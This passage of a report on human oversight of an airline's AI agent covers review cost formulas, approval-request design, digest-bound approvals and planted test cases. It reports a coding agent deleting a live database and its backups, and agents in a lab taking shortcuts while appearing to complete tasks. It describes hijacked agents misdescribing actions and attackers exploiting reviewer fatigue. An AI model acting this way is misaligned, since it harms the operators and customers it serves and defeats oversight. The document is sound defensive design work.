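AWS therefore recommends that code make the final decision on an action's class. A model's suggested class can be an optional input, provided code rechecks it. One safe approach is to let the model raise the class but never lower it. Misleading input to the model could then cause an unnecessary review, but it couldn't help a payment avoid one. The code can also use current conditions, such as an unusual number of requests or a login from an unfamiliar place.

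*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a compromise for an agent that uses web pages. Its developers mark each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs a person's approval, and scrolling never does. A model judges only the "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, because their effect depends on the page. A hostile page could still mislead the model about what a button does. An airline whose agent uses a dozen known booking tools can avoid most of this problem by classifying each tool, and each range of amounts, in advance.

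AWS's advice on what to do with each class is less consistent. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, lets medium-risk ones run with a notice to the operator, and requires approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. But the baseline in AWS's human-in-the-loop guidance requires a reviewer even for low-risk changes. An airline that followed that baseline would send every seat change to a reviewer, who would soon start rubber-stamping them, a problem the same guidance warns about.

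### When a human review is worth its cost

For the actions that reach the fourth step, the airline needs to know whether a person's time is worth spending. Let *p* be the chance that an action breaks a rule, *L* the loss if it does and goes ahead, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *w* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review, it falls to *pL*(1 − *c*), but the airline also pays *w*. Review is therefore worthwhile when

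*p* × *L* × *c* > *w*.

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends three minutes on each action, each review costs $3 (*w*). If the reviewer catches 60% of violations, reviewing a hardship refund with a 4% chance of a $3,000 mistake prevents an average loss of $72, but reviewing a seat change with a 1% chance of a $20 mistake prevents an average loss of only 12 cents.

With the same numbers, a single cut-off for "suspicious" actions doesn't work, because review is worth its cost for the $3,000 mistake when *p* is above about 0.17%, but for the $20 mistake only when *p* is above 25%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for software that reads invoices and bank statements, using the error rate that remains after review instead of a catch rate.

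*c* is easy to leave out by mistake. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold from only the cost of labour and the cost of an error, which is correct only if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches only 5% of violations, *p* has to be 20 times that threshold before a review is worth its cost. The paper also shows that costs rise when the agent's estimate of its own accuracy is biased, so the airline would do better to estimate *p* for each type of action from past cases that staff have audited.

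Besides wages, the cost *w* includes the delay that each review imposes on everything behind it in the queue (*Queue & AI*, 2026). The airline should also count the cost of the legitimate requests that reviewers refuse.

If every action had the same *p* and *L*, the airline would review either all of them or none under the formula. Papadakis describes a similar rule long used in factories, a criterion from the statistician W. E. Deming under which a manufacturer inspects every incoming part or no parts, depending on the costs and the defect rate. Sorting actions into classes lets the airline review some classes and not others. Deming's criterion assumes a stable process, so the airline should recalculate after changing the agent's model or discovering a new kind of fraud.

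Sometimes more actions pass the test than staff have time to review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that the best use of a fixed number of reviews is to pick the cases with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the cases most likely to be wrong. With the same reviewer, a $9,000 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong should come before a $100 refund with a 30% chance, because the expected losses are $90 and $30.

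Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as the queue grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews. When she reviewed all 125 coding actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42% when an automated guard sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions, even though the guard let some dangerous ones pass. These results depend on how fast the simulated reviewer tires. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one bad request among dozens of harmless ones.

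So an extra review can cost more than its own *w*. Suppose an airline doubles a review queue that contains eight $3,000 violations a day, and the catch rate drops from 60% to 50%. The airline loses another $2,400 a day on those violations, before paying for the additional labour.

### Three ways to check 10,000 actions

The following comparison shows how much the division of checks could matter. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow.

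The airline's agent takes 10,000 actions a day. Forty break rules that code can check, costing the airline $300 each, and ten break rules that need judgment, costing $3,000 each. With no checks, the airline loses $12,000 + $30,000 = $42,000 a day.

In plan A, people approve every action, spending 30 seconds on each. This takes about 83 hours and costs $5,000 at $60 an hour. They catch 5% of violations, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts. The violations they miss cost $39,900, so the total is $44,900, more than the airline would have lost with no check.

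In plan B, code stops 98% of the checkable violations. The airline also selects 200 actions for people to review, including eight of the ten judgment violations. Reviewers spend three minutes on each action and catch 60% of the violations they see, so they stop 4.8 a day on average. The remaining violations cost $15,840 and the labour costs $600.

In plan C, the airline writes code for everything. The checkable rules work as well as in plan B, but the judgment rules are replaced with crude checks, such as searching a message for the word "compensation". These checks catch one of the ten violations. The remaining violations cost $27,240.

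Code also blocks some legitimate actions. We assume 40 false blocks a day in both B and C, each costing $20 in staff time and annoyed customers.

| Daily cost | No checks | A: people approve everything | B: code, then people for 200 actions | C: code for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable violations | $12,000 | $11,400 | $240 | $240 |
| Judgment violations | $30,000 | $28,500 | $15,600 | $27,000 |
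| Reviewers' time | $0 | $5,000 | $600 | $0 |
| False blocks | $0 | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| Total | $42,000 | $44,900 | $17,240 | $28,040 |

Plan A breaks even when the reviewers prevent $5,000 of losses a day, so they need a catch rate of 5,000 ÷ 42,000, or about 12%. Even at the 13.6% that Anthropic measured across all its testers, plan A would save only about $700 a day. Reviewers spend most of their time on low-risk actions. The average expected loss per action is $4.20, so at a 5% catch rate, a 50-cent review prevents 21 cents of loss.

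Plan C costs $10,800 a day more than plan B, but it could look better to a manager because it has no reviewers to pay and its reports show full compliance. Those reports cover only the rules as coded, so the nine judgment violations that go through each day are recorded as having passed every check.

The table leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the gates, which plans B and C share, and any losses from reviewers refusing legitimate actions. If plan B's reviewers wrongly refused 6% of the legitimate requests they saw, as the participants in Yan's experiment did, the airline would lose about $230 more a day, at $20 per wrong refusal.

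### Which assumption matters most

The number of judgment violations plan B stops depends on two assumptions, the 60% catch rate and the selection of eight violations out of ten. This table shows how plan B's total daily cost changes with them.

| Judgment violations among the 200 actions | 60% caught | 30% caught | 15% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | $13,640 | $22,640 | $27,140 |
| 8 of 10 | $17,240 | $24,440 | $28,040 |
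| 5 of 10 | $22,640 | $27,140 | $29,390 |
| 2 of 10 | $28,040 | $29,840 | $30,740 |

Plan C costs $28,040, so plan B is cheaper only if its reviewers stop more than 1.2 judgment violations a day. Halving either assumption adds the same $7,200, because the two are multiplied together.

The catch rate probably matters more, since the evidence about it varies widely. The experiments on people reviewing agents found rates from 13.6% to 59.6%, and plan B uses a rate at the top of that range. Bad actions are also much rarer in plan B's queue, at one in 25, than in the experiment that produced that rate. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad actions, plan B would cost $28,376 a day, slightly more than plan C.

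The reviewers would still be worth paying for, because they would prevent $3,264 of losses for $600 of labour. Plan C would do better only because its crude substitutes stop a $3,000 violation without any labour, and the airline could also use them to flag cases for reviewers.

The airline will find it harder to check that eight in ten violations are selected for review. It knows which actions its reviewers refused, but it learns about violations among the other 9,800 actions only if someone examines them.

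Other assumptions matter less to the choice between B and C. If code caught 90% of checkable violations instead of 98%, both plans would cost $960 more. Twice as many false blocks would add $800 to both. The $3,000 loss greatly affects the totals, but plan B stays cheaper as long as a judgment violation costs more than about $158.

### Where expected loss is a poor guide

The formula needs a believable value for *p*, which is hard to get for a rare disaster. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same request deleted the backups, and the company was down for 30 hours. Anyone who had assumed the backups made a deletion reversible would have greatly underestimated the loss.

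Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very small estimates deserve suspicion. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the reasoning behind the estimate is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose an engineer calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that a bulk-update tool destroys the airline's bookings. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times her estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

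This can reverse the decision. If the disaster would cost $50 million and a reviewer would catch 60% of such requests, a review is worth 3 cents by her estimate and $30 by the corrected figure. If each review costs $3, the airline would skip it based on her estimate but pay for it based on the corrected figure.

A clean record must be very long to show that serious errors are rare. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error. For one in a million, the airline would need about three million. Lonkar also recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error, because a good average can hide a high rate of one of them. For the bulk-update tool, the airline should remove the agent's ability to delete bookings and keep a backup the agent can't reach, instead of relying on a reviewer who may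 miss a deletion request.

Expected loss also depends on whose losses the airline counts. Suppose the agent wrongly removes a passenger's wheelchair assistance and she misses her flight. The airline might put the loss at a $200 voucher, but she had a right to board like everyone else. The airline also keeps the money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, so a formula that counts only the airline's losses would never justify reviewing refusals. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people affected by an agent's action need a way to challenge it and get a review. The airline should offer that review for decisions like these, whatever the formula gives.

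The law can settle the choice regardless of the arithmetic. The GDPR entitles people to human intervention in some significant automated decisions, and in those cases the airline has to provide a person even if *p* × *L* × *c* is far below *w*. US rules require an automatic block on trades above a credit limit, so a firm can't use a human reviewer instead, however accurate the reviewer is.

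## Designing the approval step and correcting the division over time

Human review is worthwhile only if reviewers catch enough violations, which depends partly on what the approval request shows them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused 12 actions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which it built from raw invoice rows. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To spot the problem, a reviewer must know both the user's restriction and where the file's contents came from.

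Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

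Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the effect may have helped further, but only 20 people saw each design, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. People took about twice as long to judge the fuller requests as the short description, and they refused slightly more legitimate actions. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than an airline would see, so reviewers of real refunds would probably miss more of the unsafe ones.

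### What the request should show

A refund request should show the reviewer the amount, the account that will receive it, the ticket, and whether staff could get the money back. It should also include what code has already confirmed, the text of the rule, and the question that code couldn't settle. A reviewer who sees only `pay_refund(T7, 640)` has to work out the rest herself, and may spend her time rechecking who owns the ticket.

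The program around the agent should write the approval request from the actual tool call, because a mistaken or hijacked agent may describe its action wrongly. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill tested this in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described the action and 98% when trusted software displayed the actual call. With the trusted display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study didn't test human reviewers, who might improve less.

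The agent's explanation should come below these facts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs an agent, puts the system's warning before the agent's words. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgment.

Reviewers need a clear request, even when they have a full log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues point out that it also increased their false confidence. The log should still be one click away so that reviewers can check any claim in the request, and the request should clearly identify any missing evidence.

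### Binding the approval to one action

A clear request protects the airline only if the action that runs is the one the reviewer saw. European rules already require this for online payments. The customer's approval code is valid only for a specific amount and payee, so changing either invalidates it. Agent software is often less strict. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure this for eight approval mechanisms, and four allowed the action to change after approval.

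UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, prevents such changes with a digest, a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. If anyone alters the data, even by one character, the digest comes out different. For a refund, the check would look roughly like this:

```
when the reviewer approves, store:
    digest of the refund (ticket, amount, account)
    reviewer's name
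    expiry time, 15 minutes from now
    a random value that works once

just before paying, require that:
    the approval has not expired
    the digest of the refund about to run is the same
    nobody has used the random value before
    the ticket is still unused and nobody has refunded it
```

The random value stops the agent from using one approval for two payments. The digest protects only the details that go into it, so if the airline left out the account, the agent could still change where the money goes. The digest also can't detect changes elsewhere, such as a colleague refunding the same ticket by hand, so the last line checks the records again. If any check fails, the program should prepare a new request for the reviewer.

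Each request also needs its own ID, so a click meant for one request can't approve another that has just replaced it on the screen. When someone stops the agent, the program should withdraw all the agent's open requests.

### One hardship refund from queue to decision

Omar bought a non-refundable $640 ticket to Lisbon for 5 June and didn't travel. On 9 June he tells the airline's AI agent that his father had a stroke and uploads a hospital letter. The airline's rule allows a refund if "a death in the family or similar hardship prevented travel".

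The gate finds that Omar owns the ticket, has flown no part of it and hasn't already had a refund. Two conditions still need judgment, so the program holds the payment and adds it to the hardship queue. The agent tells Omar that a person will decide by the next day. An employee, Priya, opens this request:

```
PAY            $640 to the card that bought the ticket
CUSTOMER       Omar, ticket T7, Lisbon, 5 June
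CAN WE UNDO IT Not without the customer's help
CONFIRMED      Owns the ticket; flew no part; no earlier refund
NOT CONFIRMED  That the hospital issued the letter
RULE           "... a death in the family or similar
               hardship prevented travel"
YOU DECIDE     1. Did his father's illness prevent the trip?
               2. Is it similar to a death in the family?
EVIDENCE       Hospital letter; conversation; similar past cases
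AGENT'S VIEW   Opens after you answer

[Approve]   [Refuse]   [Ask the customer for more]
```

Priya reads the letter, which says the hospital admitted Omar's father on 3 June and discharged him on 4 June, the day before the flight. It also says he would need someone with him day and night for two weeks, and Omar has written that there was nobody else. She phones the hospital to confirm that the letter is genuine, and decides that the illness prevented the trip, even though the discharge date might suggest that Omar could have travelled.

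The other question is harder, and a colleague could reasonably disagree with her answer. The airline has paid three earlier claims from customers caring for a seriously ill parent, and Priya decides that this one is similar enough. She records both answers and her reasons before she sees that the agent recommended refusal because of the discharge date. She keeps her answer and approves the refund.

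The program compares the digests, checks the records again and pays Omar. It saves the payment service's receipt with Priya's name and reasons, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. If a colleague had refunded the ticket while the request was waiting, the second check would have stopped the payment.

If Priya had been away, the request should have passed to another reviewer after a set time. AWS recommends normally keeping the action blocked if nobody answers. The program should also tell the agent that the request expired without a decision. Otherwise the agent may tell Omar that the airline has refused him.

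### Approving a plan, an action or a sample

A separate review like Priya's suits actions that are few, high-stakes and hard to reverse, but other work needs a different kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the kinds of review as complementary tools that operators choose based on the task's length and stakes.

| Kind of review | Airline work it suits | What it can miss |
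|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan before work starts | Rebooking 90 passengers after a cancelled flight | A wrong ticket number in one step |
| Approve each action | Hardship refunds and payments to new accounts | Harm that builds up over several steps |
| Audit a sample afterwards | Seat changes and standard delay certificates | Rare violations, and harm nobody can undo |

Reviewing a plan lets an employee settle questions that affect the whole job, such as whether families should stay together or elderly passengers should get the first seats. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision, but people's ability to stop the remaining ones didn't improve as much. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes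 that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later tool call. Code should therefore hold the agent to the plan, for instance by allowing changes only to those 90 bookings. As noted earlier, users reject far more plans than single commands, but that may reflect their preferences more than their vigilance.

Checkpoints help with long jobs, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. The airline's employee, for example, might check the first ten rebookings before the agent continues. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.54% less time with checkpoints along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints. These figures don't measure how many errors people caught.

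Watching the agent continuously may be less effective than it sounds. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that quick scans of long tasks let subtle errors through. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary may also read its approval requests less closely, but leaves this for future studies to test.

Audits work best for frequent actions that staff can reverse, but a purely random sample seldom includes a rare violation. In the earlier example of 10,000 daily actions, two judgment violations remained among the 9,800 that nobody reviewed. An employee who audited 200 of those at random each day would find one about every 25 days. She would probably find more if she concentrated on large payments and conversations that mention illness or bereavement, while keeping part of the sample random to find problems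 nobody expected.

The auditor also needs a record of what the agent did. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. In a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh saw agents take shortcuts or use misaligned data while appearing to complete tasks. An auditor who relies on the agent's own summary could miss this.

### Signs that a check is in the wrong place

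Ordinary records can reveal a wrong division of checks, but each sign has an innocent explanation that the airline needs to rule out.

| Sign | It may mean | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Under-claiming, or nobody is reading | Nearly all the requests are legitimate | Plant known bad requests |
| Decisions take seconds | Under-claiming, or nobody is reading | The requests are short and clear | Compare times for simple and complex requests |
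| Reviewers keep applying the same test | Under-claiming | Different reasons share a stock phrase | Read 30 of the cases |
| A gate never blocks anything | Over-claiming | The agent never attempts the action | Send a known violation through a test system |
| Reports show full compliance while customers complain | Over-claiming | Customers dislike the written rule itself | Compare the complaints with the written policy |
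| Staff settle exceptions outside the system | Over-claiming | Staff are doing favours | Trace vouchers and manual payments that follow a refusal |

Trends are often more informative than a single month's figures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for review times that don't rise when the agent's actions become more complex. Either could mean that reviewers have stopped reading.

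Most evidence of over-claiming is outside the gate's own log. Suppose spending on goodwill vouchers doubles in the month after a new refund gate goes live. Staff may be compensating customers whose refunds the gate wrongly blocked, but nobody will notice if one department reads the gate's reports and another pays for the vouchers.

### Planted test cases

An approval rate can't show how many bad requests reviewers miss, so the airline has to plant some. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain if they spot too few. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. But screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small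 purse. If screeners recognise the tests, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons.

Staff can make a realistic test by copying an old refund claim, changing the names and adding one definite fault, such as a hospital letter dated a month after the flight. The payment tool must reject the planted claim whatever the reviewer clicks, and no real customer should be waiting for the answer. Some planted claims should be legitimate, or a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

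Omar's claim would be a poor test, because a careful reviewer might have refused it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out that measuring error detection requires a fixed standard of what counts as an error, and that for value judgments somebody has to choose that standard. For claims like Omar's, the airline can instead give the same case to several reviewers and have them discuss any disagreement.

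Thirteen bad cases are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 10% from one who catches 50%. Let *X* be the number of cases she catches and *c* her true catch rate, and suppose the airline sets the pass mark at four. Then

P(*X* ≥ 4 | *c* = 0.1) ≈ 3.4% and P(*X* ≤ 3 | *c* = 0.5) ≈ 4.6%,

so either reviewer has less than a 5% chance of getting the wrong result. If she handles 100 requests a day, one planted bad case in every 150 or so would give the airline its answer in a month. Distinguishing 30% from 50% with the same confidence would take more than 60 cases. To compare two designs of the request screen with one planted case per person, the airline would need about 20 people per design for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 50%.

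Planted cases can also make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports an experiment in which 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 trials with known answers and feedback raised the share of ordinary targets they found without increasing false alarms. When the researchers used two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often they planted each kind. An airline that plants only faulty hospital letters may therefore do little to help reviewers notice payments to the wrong account.

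Several other measures have failed to reduce the effect of rarity in visual searches, including making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at, and splitting the display in two. Having a second person repeat the search helped in some studies but not others. Reading refund claims is a different task, but these results give the airline little reason to expect a ten-second delay on the "approve" button to help much.

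Practice may help. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51.4% in the second. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without the agent, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. These measures come largely from research on other kinds of work, so the airline should use planted cases to test whether they help its own reviewers.

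Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge employees' performance. The airline should tell reviewers that it plants cases. If a reviewer misses several, the airline should respond with a break, a different task or more training.

### Moving a check between people and code

Suppose reviewers keep seeing one kind of hardship claim. A customer booked two of the airline's flights separately, the first one arrived late, and she missed the second. Staff have approved 118 of the 120 such claims in the past six months. The airline's records contain both bookings and the arrival time, so code could probably decide most of these claims. The airline could move the check like this:

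1. **Find the rule that reviewers are applying.** In both refused claims, the customer had left only 25 minutes between flights, so staff were using a condition that nobody had written down. A manager has to decide how long a gap is reasonable, and chooses 90 minutes.
2. **Test whether the decisions are really consistent.** Tired reviewers who approve everything also look consistent. Two employees therefore judge 60 old claims without seeing the original decisions. If the proposed rule matches their answers on all 60, it probably disagrees with careful reviewers on fewer than 5% of such claims.
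3. **Run the code without letting it decide.** For a month, the program records what it would have done while people continue to make the decisions, and someone reads every case where the two differ.
4. **Automate only the clear cases.** Code pays claims that meet every condition, up to a set amount, and sends the rest to a person.
5. **Keep auditing.** Someone checks a sample of the automatic payments each month, and the rule lapses after a year unless a manager renews it.

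AWS gives similar advice on standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an action that a person has approved once. It says they should be narrow and easy to revoke, and that high-risk actions should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. It also helps to base rules on real decisions. When Yan asked participants to write rules in advance, they mostly chose "ask", which left the decisions unsettled.

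People should take a check back from code when exceptions to it accumulate. The airline can set a threshold in advance, such as staff overturning more than 5% of a gate's refusals in a month. The count should include wrongful refusals found in audits, because many customers never complain. Once a gate passes the threshold, it should hold the requests it would have refused until a person reviews them.

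Someone then reads the overturned cases. Suppose the approval gate refuses delay certificates for flights that landed less than three hours late. If most of the exceptions involve planes that landed within that limit but waited an hour for a parking stand, an engineer can base the rule on when the doors opened and return the check to code. If instead one passenger waited for a wheelchair and another was held up by a medical emergency on board, no single data field will cover all the exceptions. People should then decide whether the delay qualifies, while code still confirms who was on the flight and whether the airline has already paid them.

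Each move needs a record with the old and new rules, the cases that justified the change, the approver's name, the date and instructions for reversing the change. The approver should be someone responsible for refund policy. The agent must not be able to change the rule, and neither should an employee whose targets depend on fast approvals, given how often Citigroup's traders changed their own order limits without permission. A duty manager should be able to return a check to people immediately, but the airline may then need more reviewers to keep the queue short.
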